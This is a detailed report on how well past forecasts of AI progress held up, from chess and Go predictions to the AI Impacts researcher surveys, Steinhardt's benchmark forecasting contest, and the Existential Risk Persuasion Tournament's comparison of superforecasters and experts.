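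Go programs improved dramatically after researchers began using Monte Carlo tree search around 2005, but progress had slowed by 2014, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*. In its simplest form, the method plays many random games to the end from each promising move and counts how often they lead to a win, so nobody has to write a formula for judging positions. The best programs in 2014 played like strong amateurs and needed a four-stone head start against a top professional. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who co-wrote the article, thought it plausible that a program would soon beat the Go masters, although ten years earlier he had not expected that to happen in his lifetime.

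In 2014, the Go programmer Rémi Coulom was asked when a machine would win at Go without a head start. He said, "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like making predictions. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent risk proponent, also estimated about a decade. These were reasonable guesses if programs kept improving as they had been.

AlphaGo's designers added deep neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. They trained one 13-layer network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server (Silver, 2016). They then improved the program by having it play against itself. The networks helped the search focus on good moves and judge the resulting positions, which earlier programs had failed to do well.

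Money mattered too. One Go event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in an October 2015 match, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Forecasters could not have known from past ratings that a large company was about to invest so heavily in the problem.

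When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten a professional, specialists were surprised. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, as saying that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Yet Bostrom described the technology as continuous with several years of earlier work, in an article excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016). The techniques were publicly known by May 2014, when a reader named Alex Lamb asked, in a comment on *The Mystery of Go*, whether anyone had tried deep neural networks and reinforcement learning on Go, though even he expected the results to fall short of the best programs.

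### The size of the errors

| Forecaster | Field | Date of forecast | Predicted year | Actual year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | | | | | |
| Herbert Simon | AI and economics | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Hubert Dreyfus | Philosophy | 1965 | None given | 1997 | Cannot be scored |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive science | 1979 | Never, for a program that only plays chess | 1997 | Wrong, but not in years |
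| Garry Kasparov, on the defeat of any grandmaster | Chess | 1988 | 2000 or later | 1988 | At least 12 years too late |
| Hsu and colleagues | Computer engineering | 1990 | 1992 at the earliest | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Ray Kurzweil | Futurism | 1990 | 1998, or by 2000 | 1997 | 1 year too late, or correct |
| **Go** | | | | | |
| Piet Hut | Astrophysics | 1997 | About 2097 | 2016 | 81 years too late |
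| Feng-hsiung Hsu | Computer engineering | 2007 | By 2017 | 2016 | Correct |
| Rémi Coulom | Go programming | 2014 | About 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | 2014 | About 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |

Measuring errors in years makes later forecasts look better. Hut expected a wait of 100 years when the true wait was 19, an error of 81 years. Coulom expected ten years when the true wait was just under two, an error of about eight. Both overestimated the wait about fivefold, so in relative terms Coulom, the specialist, did no better than Hut, the astrophysicist, despite having seventeen more years of evidence.

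Readers cannot rank the fields from this table, since most fields have only one or two people in it, and later writers remembered some of these forecasts because they were so wrong. The forecasting method may matter more than the field. Hsu and Kurzweil both reasoned from how far ahead computers could search, and their dates were the closest. Kasparov knew chess better than any of the others, but he could not infer from that how fast the machines were improving.

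### When a task falls, and what that means

A match settles a forecast of when a machine will win at chess, but a forecast of what the win will show needs a separate test. Hofstadter's prediction included one, since he expected the winning program to have general intelligence and other interests. Hsu's team separated the two questions, writing in 1990 that a match against Kasparov would not reveal whether machines can think.

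Dreyfus made a similar point the day after Deep Blue's victory, on the television program The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. He said the result had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent like people, because chess is cut off from everyday life and a computer can win by calculation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused him of moving the goal posts. Dennett asked him to name some tasks that Cog, a humanoid robot Dennett was helping to build, could never do, and to promise not to reject a later success because Cog had done the task in the wrong style.

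Dreyfus was right that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence. McDermott agreed that the machine was too narrow to count as intelligent, since it could not recognize a chess piece or discuss a game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that "blind" search can never amount to intelligence, because single brain cells operate just as blindly.

How much credit skeptics deserve for this depends on what they said before the match. Dreyfus deserves some, because he said in 1965 that computers could in principle solve formal problems. But he also classed chess as uncomputable in practice, partly because he thought nobody could turn experts' judgment into rules. Deep Blue's designers got around that problem by combining search with a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, which let the machine use experts' choices without anyone explaining them.

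Hofstadter, who later changed his mind about AI more broadly, gets no credit on this point because he had said that a champion chess program would need general intelligence. Davis defended him "in a deeper sense", arguing that Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game to find the machine's weaknesses. Davis added that the main point would stand even if a later program won, so no chess result could count against it.

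People who thought chess required general intelligence, and then saw a machine without it win, have reason to be less sure which other tasks require it. Some critics chose a new task instead. In 1998 the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord called chess too easy a test and proposed writing fiction, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. He thought it was already clear that computers would never write better stories than humans, even very short ones.

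The same mistake can lead people to expect too much from a milestone. Johnson wrote in 1997 that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". After AlphaGo's victory, he wrote in a follow-up, reprinted by the Deccan Herald, that this no longer seemed so true. Hut admitted that he had been "way off" about the date. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Johnson that AlphaGo needed millions of examples and could not play even a similar game with different rules.

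Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and risk proponent, considered AlphaGo's success a big deal. A commenter in the forum discussion *AlphaGo* (2016) objected that his argument would have worked equally well when programs beat professionals at checkers or chess, wins that had not led to general intelligence. The objection is sound if the only evidence is that a program won at another difficult game, but AlphaGo's methods were also new. Deep Blue relied on chips designed for chess, whereas AlphaGo used deep networks and reinforcement learning, which later became central to general-purpose AI models.

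## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

A few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues began collecting forecasts that, unlike most earlier predictions about AI, included both a probability and a date. They wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Because she kept nearly all the questions, readers can compare the answers with events and with answers from earlier rounds.

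### Thirty-two tasks

The 2016 questionnaire covered 32 narrow tasks, including folding laundry, transcribing speech, writing a high school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker. Another task was to beat the best Go players after training on only about 50,000 games, roughly as many as those players had played, which is much harder than what AlphaGo had done.

For each task, respondents estimated the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory tried. In a second version of the question, respondents gave the probability that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

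### Levermore's scoring

Levermore scored the first version of the question in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He worked as follows:

1. He took the median answers for each task. For writing simple Python code, these were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%.
2. He looked at what respondents had expected within 5.5 years, since a laboratory might need a further year to carry out a feasible task.
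3. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about, or up to 10% if it was lower. Python code therefore counted as a 10% forecast.
4. He decided from public evidence which tasks AI had done, and calculated the Brier score.

Against the 10 tasks that he counted as done, the respondents had expected about 9, a figure he reached by giving each task a rough probability and adding them up. Their Brier score was 0.19 in the original version of his post, dated 1 March 2023. The published medians are enough to rebuild that score:

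| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Done by February 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 5 | 5 × 0.81 + 19 × 0.01 = 4.24 |
| 50% | 7 | 4 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.00 |

Dividing 6.00 by 32 gives 0.19. The five tasks that AI did despite a 10% forecast account for two thirds of the total: making a new video from a photograph or clip, transcribing speech, writing Python code, answering open-ended factual questions, and answering questions that have no definite answer. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the respondents expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

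To test whether the respondents had the overall pace right, he recalculated the score with every date shifted. Making each wait 1.5 times longer or shorter gave scores of 0.26 and 0.27 (his summary and main text differ on which is which). A factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.21 for earlier ones. The respondents' own dates scored best, although the slightly earlier dates scored almost as well.

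He also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, which worsened the score to 0.31. This suggests that the respondents had some idea which tasks would come first. But a forecaster with no such idea who gave every task a 28% chance would also have expected 9 successes, and would have scored 0.22. Judging the tasks individually improved the respondents' score by only 0.03 over that uniform forecast, though Levermore's rounding may have hidden some of their skill.

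### Disputed resolutions

Two days after publishing, Levermore changed two of his decisions in response to a reader, and the respondents' score rose to 0.21. He had originally counted the task of winning at the video game StarCraft II as achieved. DeepMind's AlphaStar program had beaten 99.8% of human players, but it had not reliably beaten the very best, as the task required. He had also counted AI as unable to explain its moves in a computer game, until ChatGPT explained its Scrabble moves to him.

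Other decisions remained open to argument:

- **Simple Python code.** The task was to write a sorting program given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models had seen many sorting programs in training. Levermore replied that the condition limited what the system received with the request, and he counted the task as done.
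- **The high school essay.** Levermore found no fully AI-written essay that had earned high marks, so he counted this as not done. He later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could probably do it, but it came out too late for him to include. With the essay counted, the respondents' score would be 0.24.
- **Angry Birds.** The respondents gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within six years. It had not happened, probably because no major laboratory had seriously tried. A task that nobody attempts may still be feasible, so requiring a public demonstration makes AI look slower than the survey's definition would.

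Changing three of the 32 decisions is therefore enough to raise the score from 0.19 to 0.24, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Levermore called the exercise a quickly written blog post and thought it should make people only slightly more willing to trust the experts' dates.

The blogger Scott Alexander graded the same survey separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He compared the year AI first did each task with the year by which respondents had given it a 50% chance of doing so. He found that respondents had placed six tasks too early and six too late. Only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% confidence interval. He at first found the accuracy "mind-boggling", but changed his mind after seeing the next survey.

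### The same tasks in 2022

In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers answered the same questions. Most were new to the survey, and only about 6% had also taken part in 2016. The table shows some of the tasks that Alexander judged AI to have done by 2023:

| Task | 50% year, 2016 survey | 50% year, 2022 survey | Year done, per Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
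| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

The 2022 respondents placed poker and Python code years in the future, although AI had already done both. 80,000 Hours puts the 2022 forecast for simple Python code at about 2027. It notes that respondents in 2023 still said 2025, although AI could perhaps already write such code in 2023 and certainly could by 2024.

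Respondents might have assumed that the survey would not ask about tasks AI had already done, and so read a harder task into the question. Alexander checked this explanation by looking at tasks AI had not yet done, which respondents had no such reason to reinterpret. The judges ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months after the 2022 survey closed, did five of these tasks. Respondents had expected them to take five, four, five, ten and nine years.

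By Alexander's count, AI did nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted and none later. This split makes their error look worse than it was, because the earliest date they had given for any task was 2024, so no forecast could have proved too early by 2023. A better measure is that they had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being done by the time AI did them. Respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order.

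Similar samples of researchers forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Alexander suspects this is because many respondents gave a wait that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. If a task seems hard but possible, "about six years" sounds sensible in any year. If AI does the task in 2022, that answer looks prescient from a 2016 respondent and foolish from a 2022 one. He tied this to a remark by Charles Platt, the critic who had challenged Vernor Vinge, that forecasters always seem to place transformative AI about 30 years away.

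The two surveys partly support him. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved six years later if respondents had predicted the same number of years' wait each time, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The dates for three tasks moved much earlier: proving publishable theorems by 29 years, matching top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest by 24, and writing a bestselling novel by 14. So respondents did revise some long-range forecasts in light of progress, even though they failed to foresee what AI would soon do.

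### Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence

The surveys are best known for their forecasts of the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi calls this a very high bar because it includes physical as well as mental tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
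|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Grace (2022) first reported a date of 2059 for the second survey, which the final analysis changed to 2060. The date had barely changed in six years, but it moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which ChatGPT was released. The 2023 paper, quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, reports that respondents also expected 21 of the 32 narrow tasks to be achieved earlier than respondents had the year before.

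The shift probably did not result from a change in the sample. Grace's team recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but researchers from the four added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. 80,000 Hours concludes that the experts were as surprised by ChatGPT as everyone else. People should revise their forecasts after a surprise, but doing so is not evidence that they can predict the next one.

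The fourth round took place in 2024. AI Impacts published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet. Only the forecasts for narrow tasks have started to reach their predicted dates, and Levermore cautions that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over several decades.

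### Six tasks after ten years

By the middle of 2026, ten years had passed since the first survey, and the dates of many of its 50% forecasts had arrived. The original calculation below uses a very small sample of six tasks, chosen for variety rather than at random. For each task, the respondents' median time for a 10%, 50% or 90% probability was exactly ten years, so their ten-year probability does not have to be estimated.

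The hardest task was proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, which the respondents gave a 10% chance. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to resolve for decades. In October, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to a much larger set of OpenAI results. One mathematician, Roman Sauer, described the solutions to two very different problems as "deeply creative".

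| Task | Ten-year forecast | Done? | Evidence | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 10% | Yes | Understanding AI; Proofs and Prompts | 0.81 |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | Yes | Levermore; Alexander | 0.25 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 50% | Yes | Levermore; Alexander | 0.25 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 50% | Yes | Levermore; Alexander | 0.25 |
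| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 90% | Yes | Levermore; Alexander | 0.01 |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 90% | No (provisional) | Alexander, as of 2023 | 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 2.38, which gives a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Almost 70% of the total comes from two forecasts, in which the respondents were too doubtful about mathematics and too confident about laundry.

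Both of those resolutions are open to challenge. The verdict on laundry is three years old, and robots may have become able to do the task since then. If they have, the score falls to 0.26. The theorem task, as Levermore lists it, also requires the AI to come up with the theorems, whereas a person posed the unit distance conjecture. Counting that task as not done would give 0.26 as well, and making both changes would give 0.13. The sample is too small to judge whether the respondents forecast well over ten years, but changing one or two decisions about what happened can change the score substantially.

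### How the wording changes the answer

Even if it were clear whether a forecast event had happened, it would be hard to say what the respondents had predicted, because their answers depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, when Grace's team asked how long it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 40 years. When they asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. If the answers had been consistent, the second median would have been 50%.

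The same effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore compared the two versions of the question for ten tasks and found that choosing a probability led to later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years when they chose the year, but a 27.5% chance when they chose the probability. If AI did so in time, the first forecast would add 0.25 to the sum of squared gaps and the second 0.53, so the wording alone could double the penalty.

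The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is far larger. After asking about a list of particular occupations, the researchers also asked about the full automation of labor, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in 2016 put HLMI at 2061 and full automation at 2138, 77 years later.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. A commenter on *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* expected a short delay while robots became cheaper and laws adapted. But both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, and a short delay would not explain a gap of 77 years. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured jobs such as the priesthood,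 which people might want a human to do, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. Alexander favors the second kind of explanation, because many of the respondents specialized in something like computer vision or robot arms and had perhaps never considered when AI would match people at everything.

Grace acknowledged the problem when she announced the 2022 results, calling the headline HLMI date biased because it left out the answers about full automation, which had been much later in 2016. People can cite the same 2016 respondents to show either that experts expect human-level AI this century (2061) or that they don't (2138).

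A single date also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. For the 2023 survey, Grace's team fitted a curve to the answers of each of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, then combined the curves. The combined forecast reached a 10% chance of HLMI within about three years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, and a 25% chance in the early 2030s. Some individuals expected HLMI within a few years and others not for hundreds of years. The date also depends on how the answers are combined. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent's 50% date was 2056, five years earlier than the date from the combined curve.

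AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis by Adamczewski, recommends merging the answers on tasks and occupations and reporting a range. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which makes the usual headline date of 2047 look early. Adamczewski is very confident that showing a range is an improvement, but only moderately confident about merging the two questions.

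*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys, too, may include too many optimists about the field, but the clearest errors in 2022 were predicted dates that were too late. Either the respondents were not especially optimistic, or their optimism did not make up for how little they knew about recent progress outside their specialties.

Changes between survey rounds are easier to interpret than the forecast dates, because the questions' wording barely changed. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Researchers clearly came to expect human-level AI sooner, although the surveys do not establish a reliable date for it.

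## Superforecasters against domain experts, 2021 to 2025

The AI researchers who answered the surveys were not rewarded for accuracy. In 2021, organizers of forecasting contests began paying for accurate forecasts of AI progress. One contest asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions, and by 2025 enough of the deadlines had passed to compare the two groups.

### Steinhardt's contest

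In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform where people win money for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level.

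| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. In 2021 the best MATH score was 6.9%, and Steinhardt thought it "wild" that the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. AI nearly reached that score three years early. Progress was slower than expected only on the altered images. This worried Steinhardt because resistance to such tricks is a safety property.

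The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google released the result from its Minerva model on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had released it a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per person for each question, Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter, and the forecasters may have been better at geopolitics than at AI. He concluded that progress had been surprising even so, because other forecasters without these limitations had also failed to predict it. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the range. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of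 their forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had entered the contest himself, thought the interface might explain his miss on MMLU but almost certainly not the one on MATH.

A reader suggested that the forecasters should have been less confident, regardless of how much they knew about AI, because few systems had attempted MATH by mid-2021 and scores on a new benchmark can jump. The best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

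Steinhardt also believed that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He based this only on his own surprise at their predictions, some conversations, and a remark from someone who had called the MATH benchmark pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH score rose to 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median. One of his methods for MATH was to list possible improvements and estimate how many points each might add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was 18. He identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

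The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters had a good range for MATH but again badly underestimated MMLU scores. When Steinhardt published his forecasts, Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%, although he calculated that combining two existing systems would already score 74.2%.

Steinhardt also looked at forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants had predicted scores for 2024, which had not arrived, so he compared their ranges with the current Metaculus forecasts for that year. Superforecasters had given AI a 5% chance of exceeding a certain MMLU score, while the Metaculus forecast was 50%. For the score to which AI experts had given a 5% chance, the Metaculus forecast was 30%. On MATH, the corresponding Metaculus forecasts were 25% for the superforecasters' score and 15% for the experts'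 score. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters.

This reversed his impression from the first year, when he had thought experts were worse than generalists. He suggested two reasons: experts who register a forecast may be better than those who don't, and people take more care over a formal forecast than over a remark in a hallway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the change as an improvement in machine learning researchers' calibration by the second year. The contest is poor evidence of that, because it has almost no formal expert forecasts from the first year for comparison, and the second-year ranking covers only two benchmarks.

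Whether a forecast was right can depend on the benchmark's rules. By August 2023, GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool that let it run code, above the 80% that the tournament's AI experts expected for 2024. One commenter on Steinhardt's review asked whether this should count. Another said no, because the questions assumed no calculator, and a system with one could solve some problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

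### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. One of its leaders was Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views of humanity's future could persuade each other, and whether good near-term forecasters hold particular views about long-term risk.

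The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the AI results with the institute, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* both reverse these two numbers. That must be a mistake, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk. The tournament's full report also lists the 80 experts by subject: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally.

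Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
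3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Participants also explained their reasoning, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone had to forecast the main risks, such as human extinction caused by AI, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the total at 59 questions. The institute later counted 172, presumably because it treated each date within a question as a separate question.

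Participants could win money for accuracy on questions up to 2030. Later questions would take too long to resolve, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewarded participants for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would forecast. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

### What the participants expected

Experts thought human extinction was much more likely than superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Hadshar reports median estimates for extinction caused by AI of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

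AI experts and superforecasters were closer on what AI would be able to do. AI experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. AI experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The two groups disagreed much more about the economic effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

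Few participants changed their minds over months of debate, which participants later blamed on the format as well as the subject. They debated in comment threads, where a reply could take more than a week, and had run out of energy by the time the two groups met. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Discussion could also make forecasts worse. One question was about the cost of the most expensive AI training run, the computation that produces a model. Some participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting back. During the tournament, the AI experts reduced one of their forecasts from $10 billion to $180 million. Superforecasters expected the most expensive run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts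 on AI risk and timelines* lists this forecast as already wrong in 2023. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there were too few early answers to measure whether discussion brought the groups' forecasts closer together on the short-run questions. He called this a flaw in the project.

### The AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI achieved. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

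| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average over four AI questions | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The fourth question in the average was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which surprised both groups even more.

Participants gave a range of possible results for each question, so these percentages are probably the chance they assigned to a result at least as good as the actual one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated group would average about 50%, because half of the results would fall in the upper half of its range. Both groups averaged much less, but with only four questions, a well-calibrated group could also do so by bad luck.

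The chance that a calibrated group would average this low through bad luck depends on how closely the four results were connected. If they were independent, such a group would average as low as the experts about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters about 0.1% of the time. But better language models contributed to all four results. If the results always rose and fell together, they would amount to a single observation, and the chances would be about 25% and 10%. The true figures lie between these extremes. The four results are fairly good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

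The experts' forecasts were closer on all four questions, as Steinhardt had expected from the partial evidence in 2023. Some of their advantage may have come from learning of Minerva's result earlier. The result appeared around the time the first forecasts were due, and in that round superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts after more of them had learned of the result, but these were still too low.

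### Overall accuracy

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own subject were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

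The experts' lead on AI is compatible with this result partly because only four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks. If each of the four AI results is treated as a yes-or-no event that happened, the group probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. If the groups had done equally well on the other 34 questions, that gap would shrink to about 0.02 over all 38. The experts would have lost their overall lead if they had scored 0.03 worse on each of those 34. The institute used its own standardized scores, so this simplified calculation only illustrates the effect.

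Experts did do worse on some other questions, including two about climate technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both the AI and climate questions, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. The experts in the two subjects were mostly different people, so one group's temperament doesn't explain the pattern. It could reflect the common tendency to be optimistic about one's own field. If so, superior knowledge explains less of the AI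 experts' lead than the AI results alone suggest. However, two subjects are too few to establish such a tendency, and AI experts probably did know more about recent results.

Forecasters had little chance to outperform one another on most of the remaining questions, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This also explains why individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Assuming no change would have predicted MATH scores after 2022 very poorly, so its success over the whole set shows how little most of the other quantities moved.

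The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. These comparisons cover all the questions, not just those about AI, so they do not show that trend extrapolation is the best way to forecast AI.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

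The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither skeptics nor proponents in this tournament could cite better short-run forecasting as a reason to trust their views on AI risk.

In an earlier result that had seemed to favor the skeptics, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring) gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. Among AI experts, the figures were 0.24% and 3%, although only five experts were in the top fifth. Other studies provide some evidence that people with better reciprocal scores also make more accurate short-run forecasts,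 so it was reasonable to suspect that the most accurate participants were also the least worried.

The resolved questions did not support that suspicion. Superforecasters' high reciprocal scores already had another explanation. They were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' answers but no better at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their colleagues thought.

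The near-zero correlation makes a strong link between risk estimates and these accuracy scores unlikely, because about 160 people answered the question about extinction from AI. In a sample of that size, chance alone will usually produce correlations between −0.16 and 0.16.

Risk estimates could still be linked to forecasting skill, because the scores measure skill imperfectly. Participants answered different selections of questions, and luck affected their scores. If lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), which a sample of this size could easily miss.

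The risk estimates may be unreliable too. In a separate survey of the public, estimates were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. In a comment on the institute's announcement, an employee expected the tournament's participants to be less affected, but nobody had tested this.

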